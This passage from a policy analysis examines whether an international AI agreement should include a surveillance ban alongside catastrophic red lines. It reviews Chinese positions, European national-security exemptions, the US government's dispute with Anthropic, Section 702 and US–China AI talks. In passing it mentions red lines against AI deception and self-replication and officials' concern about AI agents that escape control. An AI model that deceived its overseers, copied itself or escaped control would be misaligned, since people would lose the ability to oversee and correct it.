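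The government's support has limits. CnAISDA mostly represents China abroad and, as of mid-2025, showed little sign of testing Chinese models itself or regulating the companies that build them. Singer and colleagues think the government backs it mainly to gain a place in international discussions, and that economic growth remains a more immediate priority. They also suggest the group may be influencing China's leaders, citing a speech by Xi Jinping. A government that wants to be heard on AI safety has a reason to let respected scientists sign statements, whether or not it intends to adopt their proposals.

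The actions of Chinese institutions after the Beijing statement are better evidence than the signatures. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, deception and self-replication. An accompanying report tested 18 leading models against these red lines and a set of earlier warning signs. Researchers at a major Chinese laboratory have therefore made four of the five Beijing red lines measurable. However, the framework is only guidance, and developers can ignore it.

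Chinese companies' own commitments are much vaguer than the scientists' red lines. The same month, CAICT and CnAISDA released an updated set of voluntary safety commitments that 22 companies had signed. The companies promised to prevent risks in "frontier fields" but didn't define the risks, and the new version dropped the earlier one's references to particular technologies, such as AI agents. None of the scientists' five red lines appear in the document, although a state-affiliated think tank helped write it, which suggests that the red lines were not already close to government policy.

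The Chinese signatories of the Global Call were speaking for themselves and their institutions rather than for the government. The other signatories include Audrey Tang, whom the campaign describes as Taiwan's cyber ambassador, and a Chinese ministry would be unlikely to sign alongside her. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, also signed, and few people would conclude from this that Washington is ready to sign a treaty. The comparison isn't exact, because Chinese academics and institutes depend more on the state and would probably avoid a public position that it strongly opposed. Their signatures therefore suggest that Beijing tolerates calls for catastrophic red lines, which is still far from accepting the red lines themselves.

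The statements are modest evidence for premise 1. They show that influential people in China take catastrophic risks seriously, have access to officials and could help to draft an agreement. They are most encouraging about limits on terrorists and criminals, which would require the state to give up little, and much less encouraging about an international audit of China's AI rules. The scientists endorsed such an audit in 2024, but the officials who met them are not known to have accepted it. Premier Li Qiang has said that humans should always control AI, but that principle doesn't commit his government to letting anyone verify its compliance.

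The statements provide even less evidence about premise 2. There is no record that anyone proposed including surveillance in the dialogues, so its absence can't count as a Chinese refusal. The four scientists' signatures on the Global Call also can't count as Chinese acceptance of a surveillance ban, because the text didn't contain one.

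## European rules that exempt national security

Of the binding surveillance bans considered so far, Beijing seems most likely to sign one that exempts its own security forces. European governments might want the same exemption for theirs. They have negotiated two sets of binding rules on AI and human rights, and both exempt national security. The Council of Europe's convention on AI doesn't prohibit any particular use of AI. The EU AI Act prohibits some uses, but not by intelligence services.

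### A treaty without a prohibition

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). A framework convention sets out broad principles and lets each state decide how to apply them. According to Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a committee that studied the options in 2020 thought states would be more willing to bind themselves to this kind of treaty.

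The convention mentions surveillance only in its preamble, where the parties oppose using AI for repression, including "through arbitrary or unlawful surveillance". Any government can claim that its own surveillance is neither arbitrary nor unlawful. A December 2023 draft (Council of Europe, 2023) included a sharper option that condemned the "documented and ongoing" use of AI for repression "by some States", but the final preamble doesn't accuse any states.

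Article 16 comes closest to a prohibition. It requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The December draft, which was still under negotiation, would have required parties to create mechanisms for imposing such bans. Under the final wording, a government that considers its surveillance compatible with those principles does not have to ban it.

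The convention does require parties to document AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, give the people affected enough information to contest a decision, and provide a way to complain. Parties must also set up independent oversight and report to the other parties within two years of joining. These duties would apply to an ordinary police force that used face recognition. They might expose abuses, but the force could comply with all of them and keep scanning crowds.

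Intelligence services can avoid even these duties, because under Article 3 a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests. The exemption comes with an "understanding" that such activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the state's democratic institutions. Article 3 also excludes national defence entirely.

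The December draft had four versions of this exemption. Three covered only "essential" national security interests and applied only "if" the activity complied with international law. The fourth would have exempted whatever measures a government "determines are necessary", letting each government decide for itself what qualified. The final text avoids that phrase, but it is looser than the other three versions because it drops "essential" and replaces "if" with the vaguer "understanding".

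Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption. That is accurate for the convention's own duties, since an exempt service doesn't have to document its systems or answer to the new oversight bodies. But other law still applies. According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty, security activities that interfere with human rights must still have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. The report also says that the convention covers regular law enforcement, including work against "threats to public security", unless national security is at stake. However, the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, and neither document defines national security.

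### Who wanted the limits

The public record shows which governments wanted to protect companies from the Council of Europe's AI treaty, but not which ones wanted to protect intelligence services. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom tried to restrict the treaty to public bodies, as Lamont reports in *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* (2024). The European Commission insisted on including private companies. Talks reached a stalemate in January 2024, and the five governments threatened not to sign, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The British position was partly foreshadowed in 2022, when British officials, unlike several other delegations, did not ask for the treaty to cover the private sector, according to Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence*.

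The compromise lets each state either apply the convention's principles to private companies or address the risks from companies by "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the principles through the AI Act. States have no such choice for companies working on behalf of a public authority, so a police force can't escape the convention by hiring a contractor.

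Governments negotiated the national security exemption in private. Stoyanova asked the Council of Europe's staff for the states' positions and learned in April 2025 that they were not public. The committee's chair had earlier rebuked participants for leaking what particular delegations wanted. Nobody outside the talks can say with confidence which governments insisted on the exemption, or whether any opposed it. The December draft shows only that the negotiators were choosing between forms of exemption.

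Dozens of rights groups signed an open letter, published in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI Convention must not contain rights carve outs*, which urged negotiators "to unequivocally reject blanket exemptions regarding national security and defence". The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, also wanted a narrower exemption and a provision for bans on some uses, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. The final treaty kept the broad exemption and let each government decide whether to ban particular uses.

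ECNL (2023), a European centre for civil-society law, argued that governments didn't need the exemption. The European Convention on Human Rights already lets them restrict rights for national security if the restriction has a clear legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. Supporters could use the same fact to argue that the exemption does little damage, since the older convention would still apply. But ECNL noted that states outside the Council of Europe could join the AI treaty without being bound by the older convention. China would be one such state.

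### Who has joined

By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Israel and the EU (Dutch government's Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Only the EU had ratified it, at a meeting in Chișinău in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. It therefore does not yet bind anyone.

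Lamont notes that human-rights treaties tend to attract fewer ratifications when their terms are rigid. If so, the exemptions should have encouraged states to ratify. They may have helped to secure signatures, but after two years no individual state had ratified. Lamont doubted in 2024 that the US Senate would approve any major new human-rights treaty, however flexible. Governments can also be slow to ratify, so it is too early to say that the compromise failed.

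China had little chance to join the convention. The Council of Europe opened the talks to non-European states that shared its "values and aims", and eleven took part. Schwab and colleagues point out that five were Latin American and none came from continental East Asia. A country that did not take part in the talks can join only by invitation, under a clause quoted by the European Commission (2025). The convention also contains no surveillance ban, so China's absence does not show that it refused one.

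### What the AI Act forbids

The AI Act is a better test because it is binding law in 27 countries and prohibits some uses of AI. The bans in Article 5, including those on punitive social scoring and on inferring people's political opinions from biometric data, have applied since February 2025.

Police may use live face recognition in public places only to locate suspects, to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. These limits are considerably tighter than China's.

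But the restriction covers only searches that happen live or nearly so. If the police record a demonstration and run the footage through the software the following week, Article 5 does not forbid the search. The Act instead treats such software as "high-risk" and requires safeguards. The restriction also does not cover live searches that a shop or a football club carries out for its own purposes, although European data-protection law may stop them.

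Article 2 then excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation uses them. The EU had limited power to regulate these systems, because its founding treaties leave national security to each member state. But the member states wrote those treaties, and the exclusion reflects their wish to keep intelligence work outside EU control.

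Enforcement is also limited. Companies that break Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, but each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities. In June 2026 two committees of the European Parliament approved a deal with member states on the "AI Omnibus", a package to simplify how the Act applies, according to Duma's *Европейският парламент одобри гаранции за защита на гражданите* (2026). The Commission's original proposal would have postponed the duties on high-risk systems, which include the software for searching recorded footage. Schwab and colleagues cite a sceptic, Anton Leicht, who argues that repeated delays have already weakened the Act. His complaint is mainly about the companies that build the most powerful models, so it applies less to rules on police cameras.

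### An intelligence service in a railway station

Suppose an EU country's domestic intelligence service connects face-matching software to the cameras in every large railway station. The software compares each traveller with a list of 3,000 people the service suspects of spying or planning violence. It scans millions of people a week, almost none of them under suspicion.

The AI Act would not apply, because the service uses the system exclusively for national security. Article 5 would therefore not require a judge to approve the searches or limit them to offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years. If the country had ratified the Council of Europe convention, it could decline to apply that to these searches too.

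Suppose the service adds 200 organisers of climate protests to the list. The London meeting's narrower clause, against monitoring people for their political beliefs or lawful expression, was written for such cases. But a national security exemption would remove this use from the ban if the service called the organisers a threat.

The organisers could still go to court if they found out that they were on the list. National law might forbid the search, and the European Convention on Human Rights would require it to be necessary and proportionate. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy because the safeguards were inadequate. But the judges accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk if it has proper safeguards, so the court regulates mass surveillance for security purposes without banning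 it.

If the police borrowed the system to catch burglars, they would be breaking the law, because the use would no longer be exclusively for national security and burglary is not among the offences for which Article 5 allows a live search. But an intelligence service that borrowed a police system for its own work would still be exempt.

| Who searches for whom | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
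|---|---|---|
| Police search live for a burglar | Forbidden | Allowed, with safeguards |
| Police search live for a murder suspect | Allowed with approval | Allowed, with safeguards |
| Police search last week's recordings | Allowed, with safeguards | Allowed, with safeguards |
| A shop searches live for known thieves | Allowed, with safeguards | Each state chooses its own measures |
| An intelligence service searches live for spies | Exempt | Exempt if the state wishes |

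The table covers only these two instruments, and other laws may be stricter. It also depends on somebody being able to tell a national security search from an ordinary one. In a country with independent courts, a judge can sometimes reject a government's claim that a search is for national security, although security services usually keep the evidence secret.

### Police cameras in Britain

The United Kingdom has left the EU, so the AI Act doesn't govern its police. The UK signed the Council of Europe convention on the day it opened for signature but has not ratified it. Even if the UK ratified it, the convention would require safeguards for police face recognition but would not ban it.

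British ministers have encouraged facial recognition for years. In 2023 the policing minister pressed forces in England and Wales to double their searches of recorded images and to use live cameras more widely, according to ARTICLE 19. The government's surveillance commissioner called Britain an "omni-surveillance" society and warned that the police had kept millions of images of innocent people more than a decade after being told to delete them. Since then the High Court has upheld the Metropolitan Police's watchlist searches, many of which Article 5 would probably forbid in an EU country.

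ARTICLE 19 published its criticism as Britain opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit focused on risks from the most advanced AI models, and the organisation complained that the people most affected by AI had little place in it. A government that did not want to restrict its own police cameras had reason to prefer a summit limited to those risks. Governments other than China's may also find a surveillance clause inconvenient in an agreement on catastrophic AI.

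### A ban that everyone could sign

EU governments have accepted binding limits on their police that go well beyond anything in Chinese law, but neither they nor Britain have shown that they would accept a binding limit on mass surveillance by their intelligence services. Some of them may have been willing to accept one in the Council of Europe talks, which were secret, but the resulting treaty exempts such surveillance.

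A ban acceptable to all these governments would be a narrower version of the AI Act. EU member states would need an exemption for national security, and Britain would want to permit live searches from police watchlists. The ban would also leave out retrospective searches, which the AI Act does not ban. It would still forbid punitive social scoring, the inference of political opinions from people's faces, and live searches by police without legal authority. That is close to a ban on unauthorised surveillance alone, so a state would give up little by agreeing to it.

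Beijing could probably sign an agreement based on these rules. It has already moved away from punitive scoring of individuals, and its police have legal authority for their cameras. The national security exemption would cover much of its other surveillance. China's National Security Law of 2015 defines national security to include the state's political power, the people's welfare and sustainable economic and social development. Under this definition, Beijing could describe the monitoring of almost any group as national security. It already presents its policing of Uyghurs in Xinjiang as a fight against terrorism.

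Beijing might have trouble with two features of the European wording. Chinese law justifies cameras in public places on grounds of public security, but under the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the treaty still applies to ordinary threats to public security. Chinese negotiators would therefore either ask to add "public security" to the exemption or rely on their broad definition of national security. The exemption also assumes respect for human rights law and democratic institutions. China signed the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but never ratified it, so the reference to "applicable" human rights law would constrain China less than it constrains a European state. Beijing would probably want the reference to democratic institutions removed, because the explanatory report associates them with free elections and a range of political parties.

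Western negotiators could try to close the gap by defining national security narrowly, but they would have to accept the same definition for their own services, and British governments have long declined to define the term in law. They could also insist that only an independent court may decide what counts as national security. European governments could accept that more easily than Beijing could, so it would be a better test of whether China objects to limits on surveillance or only to foreign criticism. But China would probably refuse to sign an agreement with that condition.

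A surveillance ban that exempts national security would lose some of its force in Europe and almost all of it in China. In Germany or France, a judge could stop the police from using an intelligence system to catch burglars, and newspapers could report the case. A Chinese court is unlikely to reject the Ministry of Public Security's reasons for claiming the exemption.

An empty clause might still be useful to someone who mainly wants the catastrophic red lines. In the formula from the beginning, an exemption raises *q*, the chance that Beijing accepts the whole package, while lowering *S*, the worth of the surveillance ban. If *q* rises until it equals *p*, the chance that Beijing accepts the catastrophic red lines alone, leaving surveillance out is the better choice only if

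*S* < −*L*.

A surveillance clause that exempts national security could do more harm than leaving surveillance out of the agreement if governments cited it as proof that their exempt surveillance had international approval. Otherwise, including the clause does no harm and gains a little. The exemption weakens premise 3, because Beijing could keep its cameras without refusing the package, but it offers little to campaigners who want to restrict those cameras.

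Copying the European exemptions into a combined text would be risky, because both apply to the whole instrument, not just to surveillance. In an agreement that also contained catastrophic red lines, the same wording would let a military laboratory or an intelligence agency build AI systems that copy themselves without human approval. To prevent this, the drafters would have to attach the exemption to the surveillance clause alone. A government that also demanded it for the catastrophic clauses would be refusing those limits for its own laboratories, and removing the surveillance ban would not change its mind.

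## The US government's dispute with Anthropic over domestic surveillance

The US government, like China's, would have to accept a surveillance ban. In early 2026 the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, told the AI company Anthropic to drop a ban on mass surveillance of Americans from the terms on which it supplied its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The dispute shows a Western government resisting an outside limit on how it uses AI to watch its own citizens. But the ban covered only one company's models, so the dispute can't show how Washington would respond to a treaty.

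### Two restrictions

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the contract terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. The terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that kill without a human decision. The surveillance ban did not protect foreigners.

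Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms, because it could not see what the department typed into Claude, or change or shut down a model after delivering it. If the company that built the model couldn't tell whether its customer was complying, a foreign inspector would struggle even more to enforce a treaty.

In late 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a "supply chain risk", a category that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Hegseth also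 threatened to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential to national security.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump issued his order, which gave agencies that depended on Claude six months to phase it out, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies cut the company off within days. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

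OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and that the department already reflected this principle in law and policy. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. After the message leaked, he apologised in a statement published by Anthropic. Since Hegseth's clause applied to every supplier, OpenAI's prohibition presumably covered only surveillance that was already illegal, whereas Anthropic wanted a limit that also covered surveillance the law allowed.

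### Who should set the limit

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said "is illegal", according to Fox News. The department objected to letting a supplier decide what was allowed. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a court brief supporting the government, argued that a company may decline the government's business but should not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI).

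This argument is serious because voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president, and a company with different politics could use the same power to block operations that most people support. A commander might also be unable to wait for an answer from Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, said its leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction.

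Anthropic denied wanting any part in operational decisions. It said its two exceptions covered broad areas of use, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier. It also objected on technical grounds that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But its main argument was that the law was out of date. Amodei told the department that AI changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

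Both sides could be right. Elected officials should set the limits on surveillance, and the limits they have set may be too weak for a world with powerful AI. In that case the solution is new legislation or a treaty, and a contract is at best a temporary substitute.

### What the law leaves open

American law does not ban "mass surveillance" by name. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and the police usually need a warrant to listen to someone's calls or read their email. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that they also generally need one to get a person's location history from a phone company. But apps also collect their users' locations, and data brokers buy this information and resell it, including to government agencies. The agencies have maintained that they don't need a warrant for something anyone can buy.

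Suppose an agency buys location data for ten million phones. The data doesn't include names, but it is easy to identify someone whose phone is at one address every night and another every weekday. An analyst could work out who attended a particular protest, then look up where those people worship and whom they visit. This takes days for even a few people, so most people used to be protected by the amount of work involved. A language model could write a profile of each of the ten million phone owners. If every purchase was lawful, an "all lawful uses" clause might allow this, although it is plainly mass surveillance in the sense used here.

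Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act leaves a second gap. It lets intelligence agencies make American phone, email and cloud companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The agencies choose individual targets, an estimated 349,823 of them in 2025, but don't have to suspect them of a crime. They also get the messages Americans send to those targets. The FBI can search the collected communications for information about an American without a warrant. It made 7,413 such searches in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

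| How the government gets an American's data | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Listening to their calls in a criminal case | A warrant |
| Demanding their location history from a phone company | Usually a warrant |
| Buying their location history from a data broker | Payment |
| Searching for their messages in the Section 702 collection | Approval inside the FBI |

Parnell's statement that mass surveillance is illegal is therefore true of some methods but doubtful for others. If the department had no plans to use the doubtful ones, it could have accepted Anthropic's restriction without giving anything up. The public record doesn't show whether it refused because it had such plans, because it objected to the restriction in principle, or because nobody could say exactly what "mass surveillance" covered.

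### A law that lapsed without stopping

Congress has been arguing over Section 702 for most of 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reported that in April, Republicans worried about privacy helped defeat a five-year extension and an 18-month extension, and that the House then passed a 45-day extension by 261 votes to 111. The law lapsed on 12 June without a further extension.

The collection continued anyway. *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, from the Congressional Research Service, explains that a special court approves the programme's rules for a year at a time, and that orders already in effect remain valid until they expire. The court approved the latest rules on 17 March 2026, so the agencies can continue until March 2027, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns for tighter limits. When Yahoo refused to comply during a similar gap in 2008, the court ruled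 against it.

In November the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before January, when a Democratic majority that would probably reform the programme takes over. Two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, were also pushing for renewal before the new Congress arrived, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

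The Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other groups wrote to Congress on 12 November to oppose using the defence bill in this way. They want Congress to require agencies to get a court order before searching the collection for Americans' private messages, and to stop the government from buying data it would otherwise need a court order to obtain. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether the bill would include Section 702.

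### Two courts, two answers

The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. Anthropic won in one court and lost in the other.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for public criticism of the government, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She doubted that officials really saw Anthropic as a saboteur. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and the government later discussed working with the company on its Mythos model.

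The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major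 cases since 2018.

Neither case will decide whether the department may use AI for mass surveillance. Even Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier, so if Anthropic won both cases outright, Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule would still apply to everyone who wants a contract.

The judges' disagreement affects what can be inferred from the dispute about a treaty. If Lin is right, the harshest measures were a response to public criticism and are weak evidence of how strongly the government objects to limits on surveillance. But an April order from the D.C. Circuit, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), had described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the designation. Scientific American also reported that an official had told Axios before the break that Anthropic would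 "pay a price for forcing our hand", which suggests that the refusal itself caused some of the anger. Either way, the demand for "all lawful uses" came before the public quarrel, so it is better evidence of the government's objection to limits than the punishment is.

### From a contract to a treaty

A treaty would avoid the government's main complaint about Anthropic. The president would negotiate it and the Senate would vote on it, so no private company would have a veto. An official could, without contradiction, reject Anthropic's terms and support an international ban on the same conduct.

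But Michael also complained, in his memorandum justifying the designation, that Anthropic's terms would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". A surveillance ban that stopped agencies from buying data in bulk would do that too. The administration would probably accept a ban that only restated existing law, as it apparently did with OpenAI. Like the European exemptions for national security, such a ban would let the security services carry on as before.

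The fight over Section 702 suggests that some members of Congress would go further. Members of both parties want a warrant rule, and they had enough votes in April to block a long extension. The senators among them could be the ones who support a treaty only if it restricts surveillance. However, they can't vote on a treaty until the president sends it to them, and this president's officials are asking Congress to restore the surveillance law. A later president might be more willing to send such a treaty, although leaders of both parties have supported renewing Section 702.

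Negotiators would also have to decide whom the ban protects. Anthropic's restriction and the proposed warrant rule both cover only Americans. If an international ban covered only a state's surveillance of its own population, Washington could keep most of what it does under Section 702, while Beijing would have to change how it governs. Chinese negotiators could reasonably call that one-sided and ask for protection against foreign surveillance too. Including that protection would restrict US intelligence agencies much more and make the ban harder to get through the Senate.

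American reluctance strengthens the case for leaving surveillance out of the agreement. In the formula from the beginning, *p* and *q* are the chances of success for the catastrophic red lines alone and for the whole package, so both depend on Washington as well as Beijing. Suppose Beijing is half as likely to accept the package as the red lines alone, and the surveillance clause makes no difference to Washington. Leaving surveillance out is then better if *C* > *S* + 2*L*. If Washington is also half as likely to accept the package, and the two decisions are independent, *q* falls to a quarter of *p* and the condition becomes 3*C* > *S* + 4*L*. Someone who valued the surveillance ban as highly as the catastrophic red lines (*S* = *C*) and saw no harm in silence (*L* = 0) would be undecided in the first case and would leave the ban out in the second.

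The halves are only illustrative, but the argument against bundling doesn't depend on China alone, because the US government could still reject the package even if a concession persuaded China to accept it.

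## US–China talks on AI from 2024 to 2026

If surveillance is what keeps China from accepting catastrophic AI red lines, talks that leave surveillance out should make progress. The United States and China held official talks on AI under Joe Biden in 2024 and Donald Trump in 2026, and neither president is known to have asked for a surveillance ban. The talks have produced a joint statement about nuclear weapons, a dialogue on AI risks and a promise to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but no binding limit on AI.

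### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their officials should discuss AI, and the officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House said afterwards that the American side had explained its approach to AI safety and had raised "misuse of AI, including by the PRC". It did not specify the misuse, which could easily have been surveillance, cyberattacks or disinformation. China's foreign ministry said that its side had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI, then mainly the controls on advanced chips. China also wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI.

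Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed on their statement about human control of nuclear weapons, and both governments published it. According to the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi also listed four "red lines" that the United States must not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and its right to development. He used the term in its older diplomatic sense, for subjects that other governments should leave alone.

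Xi's list is probably the best official evidence for premise 2, that Beijing would refuse binding limits on its own surveillance. A surveillance ban would touch the second item and arguably the third. But American chip controls touch the fourth, and Beijing has kept talking to Washington despite them. Xi also agreed to the nuclear statement with a president whose government had often criticised China's human-rights record. Beijing evidently doesn't end all talks whenever another government crosses one of these lines.

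The Geneva officials did not meet again before Biden left office. Trump then began a trade war with China, and the two governments held no official AI talks until September 2026. The election, the new administration and the trade war are enough to explain this gap. Someone who opposes bundling might instead blame the American remark about misuse, but the nuclear statement came after Geneva, so the timing doesn't fit.

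### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, said the summit had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two governments. The American specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the newly announced consultation channels would achieve.

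The Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng began discussing AI with the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence at the end of a report on trade. Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks, whereas these three officials also negotiate tariffs and mineral exports. They can therefore exchange an AI commitment for a commercial one more easily, and are less likely to bring up human rights.

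Xi visited Washington later that week. The two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence", and China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". In both announcements, the dialogue's purpose is to exchange views on "risks and benefits".

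Neither passage mentions surveillance or human rights. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report on both governments' statements, also covers military communications, tariffs, coal, rare earths, Iran and the chemicals used to make fentanyl, but not human rights.

Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

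The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for November. Bessent expected them to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had also hoped earlier for a consensus on major risks such as AI agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

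Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would cover much more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. However, the agreement would require only that a human be "involved", and a person who approves a list of targets in ten seconds would meet that requirement.

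The Chinese account of the meeting does not include this agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It doesn't mention military decisions, surveillance or human rights, although Xi did raise Taiwan, the first of his four red lines from Lima. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence of Chinese consent than the nuclear statement, which Beijing itself published.

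There is even less public evidence of the dialogue round due in November. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Bessent's reported remarks mentions a separate session on AI, and in a 24 November column for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri still described the round as scheduled for that month. Abiri suggested that the next topic be what developers must do before they release a system. Officials may have met without announcing it, but they have not announced any result.

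### What Chinese officials want to limit

Xi has consistently urged safeguards, at the White House in September, as reported in The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), and again in Shenzhen. Keeping AI under human control is close in spirit to the red lines against self-replication and against systems that nobody can shut down. But almost every government and AI company would endorse it, and it doesn't identify anything a developer must stop doing.

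Chinese technical guidance is more specific. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which made preventing loss of control one of its principles. It also warned that AI could help extremists learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Chinese officials therefore recognise both dangers that catastrophic red lines address. However, the framework is guidance, and Beijing can revise it without consulting anyone.

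The most detailed Chinese ideas for the dialogue came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* proposed that the two governments first agree on what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. They should then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and in how much detail, and what should happen if one side doesn't report. It also proposed that China participate fully in AI discussions and that more countries be heard. The proposals did not cover surveillance.

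The proposal to attach consequences to a failure to report would turn reporting from a courtesy into an obligation, but it would require nothing beyond reporting. Yuyuan Tantian cited a person involved in the Chinese side of the talks, so the article probably reflects some official thinking, but it isn't a government position.

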